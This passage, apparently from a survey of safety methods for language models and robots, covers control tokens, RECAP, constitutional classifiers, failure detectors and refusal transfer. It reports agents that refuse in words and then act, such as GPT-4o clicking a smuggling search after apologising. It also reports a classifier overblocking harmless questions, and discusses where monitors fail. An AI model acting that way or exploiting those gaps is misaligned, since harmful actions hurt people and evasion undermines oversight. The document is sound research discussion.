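Another proposal, the constrained decision transformer, conditions the policy on two numbers, a total reward to aim for and a total cost to stay under. The cost counts violations such as collisions. A developer can tighten the cost limit without retraining, whereas constrained reinforcement learning usually fixes it before training. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the conditioning formula for any number of such totals. The formula reweights recorded behaviour in the same way as before.

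Adding a target cost as a second control token does not remove the effect of luck if the cost records only outcomes. Suppose the cost is 1 for a scald and 0 otherwise. A target cost of 0 then selects both the careful runs and the reckless runs that happened to scald no one, so the policy is again reckless 47.4% of the time. The target works much better if the cost measures something the robot controls, such as the speed of its arm while it holds hot water, because every reckless run then has a high cost, whether or not anyone got hurt.

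Setting two targets also leaves fewer runs that match. If a tenth of the runs are fast enough and a tenth are safe enough, only one in a hundred may be both, assuming speed and safety are unrelated. The 1/α in the guarantee then rises from 10 to 100. If the fast runs are mostly unsafe, the data may contain no run that is both fast and safe, and the network has to extrapolate.

### A robot that runs on "Advantage: positive"

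The strongest evidence that control tokens carry over to robots comes from Physical Intelligence. π*0.6 (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, November 2025) describes a vision-language-action model whose input contains the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" just before the actions. An action's advantage is how much better things went than the value function predicted. The training method is called RECAP.

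1. The robot attempts a task many times, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Sometimes an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A value function learns to estimate how many steps remain until success. Each step costs 1, and a failed attempt costs a large extra penalty.
3. For each moment in the data, a program works out the advantage and compares it with a threshold.
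4. The policy trains on all the attempts, good and bad, with the matching words in its input. In use, the input says "Advantage: positive".

In the later stages of training, the advantage covers the next 50 steps:

A = (rewards over the next 50 steps) + V(50 steps later) − V(now),

where V is the value function's estimate. If it expects 200 more steps now and 130 more after the 50 steps have passed, then A = −50 − 130 + 200 = 20. The robot has done 70 steps' worth of work in 50. With its command rate of 50 a second, the formula looks about one second ahead.

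The threshold is relative, set for each task so that a chosen share of the data counts as positive. During pre-training on tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations, that share was about 30%. For the robot's own attempts, it was usually about 40%, but only 10% for folding T-shirts and shorts, where the demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy. Actions from human corrections always counted as positive, on the assumption that the expert's corrections are good. Training omitted the words 30% of the time so that the policy also learned to act without them.

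The tasks lasted several minutes and would be hard for most robots. Two arms made double espressos on a commercial machine, folded many kinds of clothing, and assembled cardboard boxes for a chocolate factory. Practice on the real robot more than doubled successes per hour on the espresso and mixed-laundry tasks and roughly halved the failures. Success rates were above 90% on everything except the mixed laundry, where success was measured on the hardest item, a button-up shirt. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break.

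One experiment was especially close to a safety use. The T-shirt started in a position that often made the earlier policy fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections or new demonstrations, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time. So a label can remove one specific error from a robot's behavior with modest practice, at least when the error is frequent and a person can see it in the result.

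Amin and colleagues also tried two standard alternatives on the same data. One copies good actions more heavily than bad ones, and the other, PPO, directly raises the probability of good actions. Neither did nearly as well as the label. Korbak and colleagues found a similar pattern with text.

Physical Intelligence's own account, *π*0.6* (2025), explains why robots need this practice. A small mistake puts a robot in a situation slightly unlike its training data, where it is more likely to make a larger mistake. People can correct obvious errors, but they are bad at judging when to take over and at improving details such as speed.

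### What "positive" means for the child

The evaluation measured only the success rate and the number of successes per hour. Neither counts collisions, near misses or force applied to a person. An espresso attempt failed if the robot dropped the filter holder or spilled the coffee, but it would have counted as a success if the robot swung a full cup past somebody's face and then served it on time.

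In the kettle example, the effect of the control token depends heavily on how the label is calculated. The reckless route takes 5 steps and the careful route takes 8, so a half-and-half mixture averages 6.5. If nobody marks a scald as a failure, the reckless route counts as better than expected and the careful one as worse. "Advantage: positive" then produces the reckless route every time, and the accident rate rises from 5% to 10%.

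If a scald counts as a failure with a penalty of 100 steps, a reckless run averages 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 15 steps, including the penalty. A careful run still takes 8, so the overall average is 11.5. If the value function has learned these figures and the label uses them, the careful route is 3.5 steps better than expected and the reckless one is 3.5 steps worse. The "positive" label then marks the careful route, and the accidents stop.

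If the label instead uses what actually happened in each run, lucky reckless runs score highest. They took 5 steps when the value function predicted 11.5, an advantage of 6.5, while careful runs score 3.5. Lucky reckless runs make up 45% of the data, so a threshold that marks the top 30% or 40% as positive marks only these runs. The policy learns to be reckless every time, and the accident rate doubles even though every scald carried a penalty. This is worse than the plain "safe" label, which at least kept the careful runs.

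RECAP uses both kinds of calculation. In pre-training, the advantage is the recorded result of the whole run minus the value function's estimate, so luck counts in full. Amin and colleagues note that this way of estimating the advantage is noisier, but they chose it because it runs the value function only once per example. In the later training, luck counts only for the next 50 steps, and the value function averages over everything after that. This is an improvement, because the decision to start a dangerous movement can get a negative label before anything has gone wrong. But an arm can swing past a child's head in a second, and a dangerous movement that begins and ends within those 50 steps still gets its label from how it turned out.

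The value function also has to account for the danger, and it learns from recorded outcomes. If a reckless run causes a scald one time in a thousand, there is a 37% chance that a thousand reckless runs will include no scald at all. Rarer accidents also need larger penalties. To make the careful route better, the penalty must exceed 30 steps when the risk is one in ten, and 3,000 steps when it is one in a thousand. Physical Intelligence scales its values to lie between −1 and 0 according to the longest attempt at each task, which leaves little room for an accident that is thousands of times worse than a delay. Designers could define a separate penalty for dangerous movements and train a second value function on it. They would not have to wait for accidents, but they would have to identify the dangerous movements in advance.

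The threshold is relative, so "positive" only means that an attempt was among the better ones at its task. If every attempt in the data is reckless, 40% of them are still labeled "positive". The toxicity threshold for text was absolute, so a dataset containing only insults would have produced no "good" examples.

Developers can strengthen the label by combining the policy's predictions with and without it. This raises the label's effect to a power, which Amin and colleagues usually kept between 1.5 and 2.5 when they used this method. At higher settings, steering towards "good" pushed the robot's actions to the edge of what it had learned and could make its movements too aggressive, which is a problem if the label is meant for safety. Strengthening the label would not solve the luck problem either. In the first kettle example, a power of 2.5 on the "safe" label would still leave the policy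 reckless about 43% of the time.

### Successors in 2026

Other groups have quickly adopted the idea. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) conditions a robot's actions on the value and the future states that a world model predicts. *ALIGN* (2026) trains a model to predict the positive or negative label directly, without first estimating a score and applying a threshold, and studies how to feed the label into the part of the network that produces movements. In *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), a robot model for work at a desk, the value function learns from failures as well as successes, but the policy trains only on successful runs, with the label added to the instruction. The policy's training data would therefore include every reckless run that succeeded by luck.

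The developers of these systems mainly want robots that finish more tasks. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends that evaluations of robot policies also report how often a human had to intervene and how many safety incidents occurred. Without these figures, nobody can tell whether a higher success rate came from better technique or from unsafe shortcuts that have not yet caused an accident.

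The largest recent experiment moved away from labels in the input and instead trained more often on selected successful runs. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) pooled the practice of up to 96 robots on five tasks. The policy copies only successful runs. When a run fails, a program takes up to three seconds of what the robot saw and how it was positioned shortly before the end, finds the successful runs that passed through the most similar moments, and trains the policy on those more often. Success rates reached between 93.3% and 99.2%, with 120 trials per task on robots not used in training. On a phone-packaging task, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%.

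This makes sense for packing phones, where a successful run through a difficult moment usually shows the right way to handle it. It could backfire with the kettle. The successful moments most similar to the one just before a scald in a reckless run probably come from other reckless runs, with the kettle over the child's head, that happened to end well. The robots would then practise those moments more than anything else.

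## Classifiers that judge text and classifiers that judge actions

Control tokens change what a system tends to do. Developers can also add a separate classifier that scores a language model's inputs and outputs while people use it, and blocks anything that looks harmful. They can retrain the classifier without changing the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented example, which Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

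### Written rules and a running score

The classifier starts from a set of rules in ordinary language, which Anthropic calls a constitution. The rules list content to allow, such as explanations of school chemistry, and content to block, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed list keeps the classifier from blocking too many harmless questions. The researchers then turn the rules into training examples.

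1. A language model without safety training writes questions on each item in the rules, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another language model removes any refusals that got in by accident.
3. Programs translate, paraphrase and otherwise vary the examples, and add simulated attacks.
4. The researchers fine-tune a language model on the results, along with harmless material from contractors, to tell the two kinds apart.

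The first version used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the reply. Chatbots display replies as they write them, so the second classifier has to give a verdict before the reply is complete. For a reply with tokens t₁ to t_T and a label y, which is 1 if the whole reply is harmful and 0 if not, training minimises

BCE(y, p₁) + BCE(y, p₂) + … + BCE(y, p_T),

plus a term for ordinary next-token prediction. Here p_k is the classifier's estimate, after k tokens, of the probability that the whole reply is harmful. BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the right answer. In use, the software stops the reply as soon as the estimate passes a threshold.

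Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made two main changes. Their classifier scores the reply together with the question, because some answers look harmless until you know what the question was. They also added a very cheap first stage called a linear probe. A language model computes a long list of internal numbers for every token, and the probe takes a weighted sum of them:

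p(harmful) = σ(W · ψ + b).

Here ψ is the list of numbers, W and b are learned, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The model has already computed ψ, so the probe adds almost no computation. It checks all the traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger, separate classifier. The final score gives the probe's score and the classifier's score nearly equal weight. In training, the researchers averaged the probe's score over 16 neighbouring tokens so that one odd word could not trigger a refusal.

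### The published figures

| Measure | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get forbidden answers | Blocked over 95% in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone | One serious success in about 198,000 attempts by human testers |
| Refusals in real use | Up by 0.38 percentage points | 0.05% of queries |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

A serious success meant getting answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The two entries in the first row come from different tests, so they are hard to compare. On the human test, Cunningham and colleagues recorded about 0.019 serious successes per thousand attempts for a system of the older design and 0.005 for the new one. The 0.005 rate is based on a single success, so it is quite uncertain.

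Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals, but the new design probably accounts for a smaller drop than that. When Cunningham and colleagues ran a system of the older design on real traffic, it refused 0.073% of queries, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the original rise of 0.38 points as not statistically significant. The new system's 0.05% refusal rate includes any justified refusals, so the rate of needless ones is at most 0.05%, which is very low for a company with millions of users.

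Developers can move the threshold, as Anthropic has done. It released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a deliberately large "safety margin". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that this meant blocking requests that were probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones. A journalist set off the classifier by asking the model "What is protein?", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. In August, Anthropic added more detail on harmless uses to the biology rules and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this blocked about 85% fewer biology requests in Anthropic's own tests.

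When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable Claude model answers instead, so a false alarm leaves the user with a somewhat worse answer. Developers can tolerate many false alarms when each does so little harm.

### Why a movement is harder to label

A robot model such as RT-2 outputs strings of numbers, and the same string can move an empty cup or a boiling kettle. A classifier that receives only the numbers cannot tell which. Camera images help, but they may not show whether the water is hot. Poria and colleagues note that many of these models ignore depth, which makes the distance to a child hard to judge, and that most have no sense of touch. A text classifier usually gets everything it needs, because the question and the answer are both text.

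The harm in a movement also depends on what the robot does next. A classifier for actions would have to estimate something like

h(s, a) = P(someone gets hurt later | situation s, action a, policy π).

Putting the kettle near the edge of the table is safe if the robot's policy then slides a tray underneath, and dangerous if it then pulls off the tablecloth. So h is a value function for harm, and its value for the same movement can change when developers retrain the policy. By contrast, instructions for making a nerve agent are harmful whichever model writes them, so Anthropic can use much of the same training data to protect one model after another. The same output numbers also produce a different movement in a robot with different joints.

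The kettle and the tablecloth also show how a robot can cause harm through steps that each look harmless. Misuse of a language model can likewise be spread over several requests. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, reports that in November 2026 Anthropic opened a service for business customers that looks for this kind of misuse. A robot's classifier would need to keep track of the kettle for as long as it stayed near the edge, perhaps through several unrelated tasks.

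### Examples that nobody wants to collect

Developers can have a language model write a thousand harmful answers to train a text classifier, and nobody gets hurt. They can't collect a thousand recordings of robots scalding children to train a classifier that judges actions. Open X-Embodiment, the best-known public collection of robot data, has more than a million episodes, but these show robots carrying out tasks, and a classifier would also need examples of dangerous movements.

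Developers could stage accidents with a doll or generate them in simulation, and both are worth doing. But Poria and colleagues warn that simulators often leave out details such as reflections, surface textures and joint stiffness, and that results in simulation match real performance poorly. A classifier trained on simulated spills might learn to recognize the simulator's water and miss real spills.

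### Decisions that come quickly and cannot be undone

During the first tests of Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues found a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had flagged a reply. That is about a paragraph of text, and they could fix the fault. A similar delay in a robot would be much worse, because an arm moving at one metre a second travels 30 centimetres in 0.3 seconds, which is enough to reach a child's head.

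Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that a content filter cannot undo a physical injury, and that a correct decision may be useless if it arrives a few milliseconds late. Cutting off a harmful recipe halfway makes it less dangerous, but a robot arm that stops mid-swing may be holding a kettle over a child. A robot therefore also needs a safe way to stop.

Many robot policies output a short sequence of future movements, called an action chunk, and carry out only the first part before planning again, so a classifier can check the whole chunk before the arm moves. A planner such as MuZero produces a longer sequence to check. Filters that use geometry or fixed rules also rely on having the planned actions in advance, but they need no examples of harm.

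### Thirty-six needless stops an hour

Suppose a classifier checks ten robot decisions a second and wrongly flags a safe one 0.1% of the time. In an hour it makes

10 × 3,600 = 36,000 decisions, of which 36,000 × 0.001 = 36 are false alarms.

If a robot's classifier makes ten decisions a second and wrongly blocks 0.1% of safe actions, the robot would stop for no reason about every 100 seconds. At the 0.05% error rate that Anthropic achieved with text, it would still stop 18 times an hour. At that same rate, someone who sends a chatbot 30 messages a day would get one needless refusal about every 67 days. To keep the robot to one needless stop in an eight-hour day, the classifier could wrongly block only one action in 288,000.

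Danger is also rare. If the robot comes close to hurting someone once in 100 hours, a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces 3,600 false alarms for every real one. A family would probably switch the classifier off in the first week.

This calculation is too pessimistic in treating each decision as a separate chance to be wrong. A robot's camera images hardly change in a tenth of a second, so a confusing reflection might set off ten flags in a row but cause only one stop. If all false alarms came in groups of ten, there would be between three and four needless stops an hour.

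Text classifiers face the same problem and handle it quite well. A reply of 500 tokens gets 500 scores, any of which could stop it, yet the 2026 system refuses only one query in 2,000. This is partly because it averages scores over neighbouring tokens and because its developers set the threshold by counting refused exchanges. Robot developers can do both, but at ten decisions a second, averaging over 16 steps takes 1.6 seconds, and the kettle may have reached the child by then.

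### A detector for failing robots

Researchers have built classifiers for robot policies, mostly to detect when a task is going wrong. *SAFE* (2025) reports that vision-language-action models succeed on 80 to 90% of familiar tasks and about 30 to 60% of new ones, so a robot that detected its own failures could stop or ask for help. Most earlier detectors worked on only one task or a few. Some treated anything unlike their training data as a failure, which is a poor rule for a general-purpose robot because it constantly meets new objects.

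SAFE uses much the same trick as Anthropic's probe. Its developers found that the internal numbers of a vision-language-action model often move into a particular region when the robot is failing, even on different tasks. They trained a network with two layers to recognise this. At each step, the network g takes the robot model's internal numbers e, and SAFE adds its output to a running total:

s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t)).

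The training data consists of complete runs, each labeled "success" or "failure". Training raises the total throughout failed runs and lowers it throughout successful ones, so nobody has to mark when a failed run went wrong.

The total can only rise, so the alarm threshold has to change during the run. The developers set it with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past results to limit the error rate. They record the scores of successful runs and draw a band that contains all but a chosen share α of them. If new runs resemble the old ones, at most that share of successful runs will set off a false alarm. If α is 5% and each task takes a minute, there will be no more than three false alarms an hour, which is far fewer than 36 but still a lot for a kitchen.

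The limit often failed on new tasks. In three of the five test settings, SAFE gave more false alarms than the chosen share.

The developers measured accuracy with ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives a score of 50, and a perfect detector gets 100. On simulated tasks it had not trained on, SAFE averaged 78, compared with 74 for the best alternative. In one of the simulators, failed runs always lasted until the time limit, so a detector that only measured elapsed time would have looked perfect. The researchers therefore compared all the runs of each task at the same length.

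The results on a real robot arm were much weaker. The researchers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a lid on a pot. No method put more than 64% of success-failure pairs in the right order on tasks outside its training. The researchers suspect that real failures were too varied to fall in one region.

SAFE takes less than a millisecond, under 1% of the time the robot model needs to choose its actions, so it is fast enough to run at every step. Some alternatives sample several possible actions from the robot model and measure how much they differ. Sampling ten actions made one model about 1.5 times slower and another about 2.2 times slower.

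SAFE's developers measure warning time as the average share of a failed run that has passed when the alarm sounds, counting a missed failure as the whole run. They also marked by hand when a person would say that each run had failed. They conclude that SAFE can detect failures early in a run and potentially before they happen. But in their two examples of failures on the real robot, the alarm came after the robot had frozen in one and after an object had slipped out of its gripper in the other.

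### Failing a task and hurting someone

SAFE's labels record whether the robot completed its task, so a robot that freezes in front of an empty cup counts as a failure even though it hurts no one. As in the espresso evaluation, a run that endangers someone can count as a success, and training on it teaches the detector to give similar runs a lower failure score. Used as a safety device, the detector would therefore be misleading about dangerous movements that usually complete the task.

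Counting injuries as failures helps less than one might expect. In the earlier example of careful and reckless runs, 95 of every 100 count as successes, and 45 of those are reckless runs that ended well. Suppose that a detector recognises recklessness perfectly before anything goes wrong, but cannot predict luck. Its ROC-AUC would be

50/95 + ½ × 45/95 ≈ 0.76,

or 76 on the scale above. The first term covers careful runs, which it ranks correctly, and the second covers lucky reckless runs, which tie with the failures. So a detector that is as good as possible at recognising the danger would get a mediocre score, and its mistakes would come entirely from luck.

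The threshold is a bigger problem. If developers allow alarms in 5% of successful runs, the detector can flag only 5 of every 47 successful reckless runs, or about 11%. Reckless runs that end in a scald look the same as the others until the accident, so the alarm would sound beforehand in only about 11% of those too. About 89% of the scalds would come without warning, even though the detector recognises every dangerous run. The method for limiting false alarms treats every run that ended well as safe, so developers who follow it would raise the threshold until most reckless runs pass.

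As with control tokens, the solution is to label what the robot did, and somebody then has to decide which movements are dangerous.

### A vision-language model as the judge

The best reply is that a vision-language model, trained on images and text, could make that decision. Like a chatbot, it has learned about hot kettles from text, so it needs no recordings of scalds to recognise the danger. Developers could write a constitution for a kitchen, including "never carry hot liquid over a person", and give it to the model along with the camera images. The written rules, which are the most useful part of Anthropic's method, would transfer to robots almost unchanged.

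Whether this works depends on the judge's accuracy and speed. The SAFE paper rejects such judges for real-time control because of their "significant overhead", but it gives no figures for the delay and tests none. Its results therefore don't show whether a judge would be more accurate than SAFE, even at recognising failed tasks.

Token-based robot models produce three to five actions a second, so a judge of similar size would probably need roughly a fifth to a third of a second for even a very short answer. An arm moving at a metre a second would travel 20 to 33 centimetres in that time. A larger judge could run on a remote server, but Poria and colleagues note that this adds network delays and stops working if the connection fails. Smaller models can run on the robot, but they generally perform less well.

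Anthropic's two-stage design is a promising way to save time. If a fast probe sent 5.5% of decisions to a slow judge, as it does with text, the judge would receive 1,980 requests an hour, or one every 1.8 seconds. A judge that took a third of a second could keep up on average, and the robot could move slowly while it waited. A false alarm from the probe would cause a short delay instead of a full stop. The probe is the weak point, because the judge never checks the decisions that the probe approves.

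A vision-language model could also check the scene and the plan once before the robot starts clearing the table, when a delay of a few seconds doesn't matter. Poria and colleagues describe an early system by other researchers in which a language model plans, a vision-language model verifies and a robot model carries out the movements. A single check before the start would detect a child already standing by the table but miss one who runs in halfway through.

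A classifier could also act later. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude now rates the safety of each conversation right after it replies. On Fable 5, this catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with 1% false positives. That error rate is 20 times the share of queries that the 2026 classifiers refuse, but it is acceptable because the ratings mark conversations for later review and don't block them (BusinessToday, *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*).

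A robot company could review each day's recordings in the same way, using a slow, careful judge to look for reckless runs, including those that ended well. It could then train a fast detector like SAFE on the judge's verdicts, much as Cunningham and colleagues trained their text probe on scores from a larger classifier. Using the verdicts as a reward for the robot would be riskier, because the robot could learn to fool the judge. Even if the company used the verdicts only to train a detector, it would need to check them against staged accidents, because the detector would learn the judge's mistakes, such as failing to tell a hot kettle from a cold one.

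## Models that refuse in conversation and then act

The classifiers in the previous section are separate from the model they check. Developers also train the language model itself to refuse harmful requests, but the model often stops refusing when researchers give it tools or robot arms. This happens even though refusal training seems the method most likely to transfer, since it changes the network itself, whether that network runs in a chat window, a web browser or a robot.

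### What refusal training teaches

In refusal training, developers collect harmful requests, let the model answer each one many times, and have people or another model score the answers. Reinforcement learning then makes the high-scoring answers, such as a polite refusal, more likely. Developers also mix in harmless requests, because a model trained only on harmful ones might learn to refuse everything. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) describes such a mixture. The company's main refusal test has several thousand single requests in six languages, and a separate model judges whether Grok helped.

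Safety methods for language models are mostly applied in conversation, where the model replies to a short message and the reply gets a score. A model that avoids helping with harm would score as well as one that apologizes whenever a short message sounds dangerous. The difference only matters when the model can do something other than reply.

### The same request in a browser

Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, tested the same language models as chatbots and as agents that operate a web browser. They wrote 100 harmful tasks in two versions, changing as little as possible between them. The chat version might request an email persuading someone to reveal their social security number, and the browser version would add an address to send it to. The harm was in what the agent wrote in 47 tasks, and in a series of clicks, such as repeated attempts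 to log in to somebody's account, in the other 53. Most tasks ran on imitation websites so that nothing from them reached the public.

With no attempt to trick the model, GPT-4o attempted 12 of the 100 tasks as a chatbot and 74 as a browser agent. GPT-4 Turbo attempted 67 as an agent, and the other six models attempted between 10 and 25. The gap between chatbot and agent was smallest for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1. Another language model did most of the judging, sometimes overcounting attempts and sometimes undercounting them, but the researchers checked by hand and thought the errors were too small to change the conclusion.

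They also tried to find out which part of the agent set-up weakened the refusals. Putting a Wikipedia page of nearly 25,000 tokens before the chat request did not weaken them, except in Gemini. Giving the chatbot dummy tools, such as one for sending email, made little difference. So the drop came with the full agent set-up, in which the model sees a web page and its own past actions and has to choose the next action.

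Some agents refused and then acted anyway. In one run, GPT-4o typed a search about smuggling cash, wrote two apologies, and then clicked the search button. The software around an agent keeps asking for a next action, so a refusal in words need not end the task. Suppose a model declines 90% of the time at each step and the steps are independent. Over ten steps, the chance that it acts at least once is

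1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

This is only a rough guide because real steps are not independent, but it shows how a model that nearly always refuses could still do harm given enough chances. Developers could remove this particular problem by having the software stop at the first refusal.

### Tasks with tools, from 2024 to 2026

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, each needing between two and eight tools. One task is to find a forger on the dark web and order a fake passport by email. The tools are simulated, so the search returns invented sites and no email is sent. The harm score gives partial credit for each correct step, so an agent that tries and fails scores lower than one that succeeds.

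On plain requests, Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the tasks and had a harm score of 82.2%. GPT-4o refused 48.9%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2%, and Llama 3.1 405B refused the most, at 88.3%.

Only some newer models are better. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B refused 95.5% of the time on AgentHarm and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 84.1% of the time. Five other models refused less than 7% of the time, and two of those, with 405 and 550 billion parameters, never refused. These figures are rough because the researchers detected refusals by searching the replies for words such as "I cannot" and "harmful". An agent that apologised and then carried out the task would count as having refused.

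Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured the gap more directly. They wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and a version with tools. Twenty short programs checked the tool calls for forbidden actions, such as a trade without an approval ticket. The researchers then counted how many of the requests each model had refused in chat led it to make a forbidden tool call.

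| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Qwen3 refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat and then made an unsafe call on about 150 of them. Command R looks much safer, partly because it uses tools less often. It made a tool call on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It used tools on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

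This result has two caveats. The tool versions of the requests named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the situation, and the software recorded the calls without carrying them out. But *Mind the GAP* (2026) found the same gap in six leading models. Even with safety instructions in the system prompt, the text a developer puts before every conversation, the models refused in text while also attempting a forbidden call in 219 cases. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a web agent that failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, all of which the same model had refused when it wasn't running as an agent.

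### A familiar movement in a dangerous place

Refusal is harder to tell from incompetence in robots. SafeAgentBench and similar tests put household planners in hazardous situations and check whether they plan safely. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *HazardArena* that a clumsy robot can look safer than a more skilled one on such tests because it fails to complete the dangerous task.

The researchers paired each dangerous task with a harmless one that needs the same movement. A robot that can put a power bank on a tray has the skill to put it on a hot stove, so if it does the first and not the second, it has probably recognised the danger. The full set has 51 scenarios, and the main experiment used ten pairs. The researchers fine-tuned four vision-language-action models on 1,000 demonstrations of only the safe versions, then tested them on both versions.

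The models improved at the safe and dangerous tasks together. In simulation, π0, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones by the end of training, though its training included no demonstrations of dangerous tasks.

Completion rates understate the problem, because a robot may drop the object at the last moment. Chen and colleagues therefore also recorded when a robot "committed", meaning it reached a position where harm was imminent. π0 committed on 61% of the dangerous tasks. When the task was to push something into a power socket, it committed 80% of the time, compared with 78% for the harmless version, so the socket seems to have made no difference.

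They repeated five of the pairs on a real robot arm, using a soft mannequin in place of a baby and keeping a person beside an emergency stop. The robot completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. For handing an object to the baby, it completed 89% of the safe tasks and 82% of the dangerous ones.

The researchers used a program to generate movements in which the arm starts towards the dangerous spot and then returns to its resting position, and mixed these in equal parts with the safe demonstrations. After training on this mix, the real robot's completion rate for dangerous tasks fell sharply to 0.4%, while its rate for safe tasks stayed about the same, at 47.4%. This is the best evidence that a robot can learn a kind of refusal if its training expresses the refusal as movement.

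It's less clear how well the refusal training generalises. The refusal examples covered the same dangerous tasks as the test, and in simulation the remaining failures were mostly in pairs that look and sound almost alike, such as those involving the baby. Chen and colleagues think the models partly learned surface patterns, so a robot that has learned to pull back from sockets may not have learned why it should.

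### Force that can help or hurt

The same force can set a dislocated wrist or break it. In *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, Xie, Rice and Correll (2025) showed three vision-language models a picture and asked what force and twist a robot hand should apply. Half the tasks were helpful, such as massaging a neck, and half were violent, such as strangling it. The researchers counted a response as helpful or harmful, depending on the task, if it gave a force above a fixed level. They did not run the responses on a robot or check whether the forces would have worked.

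The models gave a force for 53% of the violent requests. The researchers then added Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics to the instructions, with an order to stop if the answer might break it. The rate fell to 19% for violent requests, but also from 50% to 38% for helpful ones. In a second test, about how hard to grip somebody's wrist or neck, harmful answers fell from 67% to 1.7% and helpful ones from 91% to 45%.

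So the safeguard made the models less useful as well as less dangerous, which matters for a robot that cares for elderly people and has to take hold of their wrists. But GPT-4.1 Mini did better than the averages suggest. It kept giving all of its helpful grips, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped giving any. The average rate of harmful grips across the three models was 1.7%, so GPT-4.1 Mini's rate was at most about 5%, down from 100% without the rule. At least on this small set of tasks, one model could tell the two kinds of grip apart once told to look for the difference.

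### Does training on actions overwrite the habit?

One proposed cause is that training a language model to act removes what it had learned about refusing. In almost every demonstration that a vision-language-action model learns from, the robot does what the instruction asks. Fine-tuning on thousands of these demonstrations could teach the model to carry out any instruction.

The HazardArena results are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it. Dangerous behaviour rose during fine-tuning, but the early versions of the models could hardly complete any task, so the rise could come entirely from greater skill. The original models may also not have had a strong habit of refusing in the first place. A direct test would be to ask the robot model in words whether an instruction is dangerous, both before and after fine-tuning, and compare its answers with what the arm does.

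Overwriting cannot explain why refusals weakened in the browser agents, because Kumar and colleagues used the same models in conversation and as agents, with no retraining in between. They suggest that web pages and action histories are unfamiliar to the models because refusal training contains short requests and few examples of agents at work. On this explanation, the refusals fail to generalise, and developers would fix that by adding examples of agents refusing.

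### Does the action bypass the refusal?

Another possibility is that the model still has the habit of refusing, but that habit doesn't affect its choice of action. This is easiest to imagine in robots such as π0, whose movements, according to Li and colleagues, come from a separate action expert. The action expert can't produce a verbal refusal such as "I can't help with that."

The best evidence comes from models that use tools, where one network produces both the words and the calls. Gupta and colleagues looked for a refusal signal among the internal numbers that a model computes. They averaged those numbers over harmful chat requests, subtracted the average over harmless ones, and scaled the result to length 1, which gives a direction r. The signal for any new request is then

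ψ · r,

where ψ is the model's list of internal numbers just before it begins its answer. In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when the harmful request came with tools. In all five, a weaker signal went with unsafe calls. If one picks an unsafe run and a safe run at random, the unsafe one had the weaker signal between 76% and 86% of the time.

The weak signal does not seem to be the whole cause of the unsafe calls. Setting it back to its value in the chat version of each request stopped between 13% and 34% of the unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, which had few to begin with. In most of these cases the model made no call at all. At least 80% of the calls the models still made were unsafe. Turning the signal up further stopped more unsafe calls, but the settings that removed nearly all of them also removed most harmless tool use or turned the output into nonsense.

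It is also doubtful that r is the refusal mechanism in every model, because removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often in chat. The weakened signal therefore seems to be part of the problem, though probably a minor part in most of these models. It mainly affects whether the model acts and has little effect on how safely the model acts.

### Is the danger only in the scene?

A request can also sound harmless but be dangerous to carry out, such as "clear the table" when there is a hot kettle on the table and a child nearby. Refusal training that depends on the wording of a request would miss this danger even if it transferred perfectly from conversation to action.

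Some of the evidence for this comes from the browser tasks, where each click may be harmless on its own but the series does harm. HazardArena tests this only indirectly in robots, because the instruction usually changes along with the scene. A typical dangerous instruction is to place the phone on the cooktop, which a careful reader could object to without seeing the kitchen.

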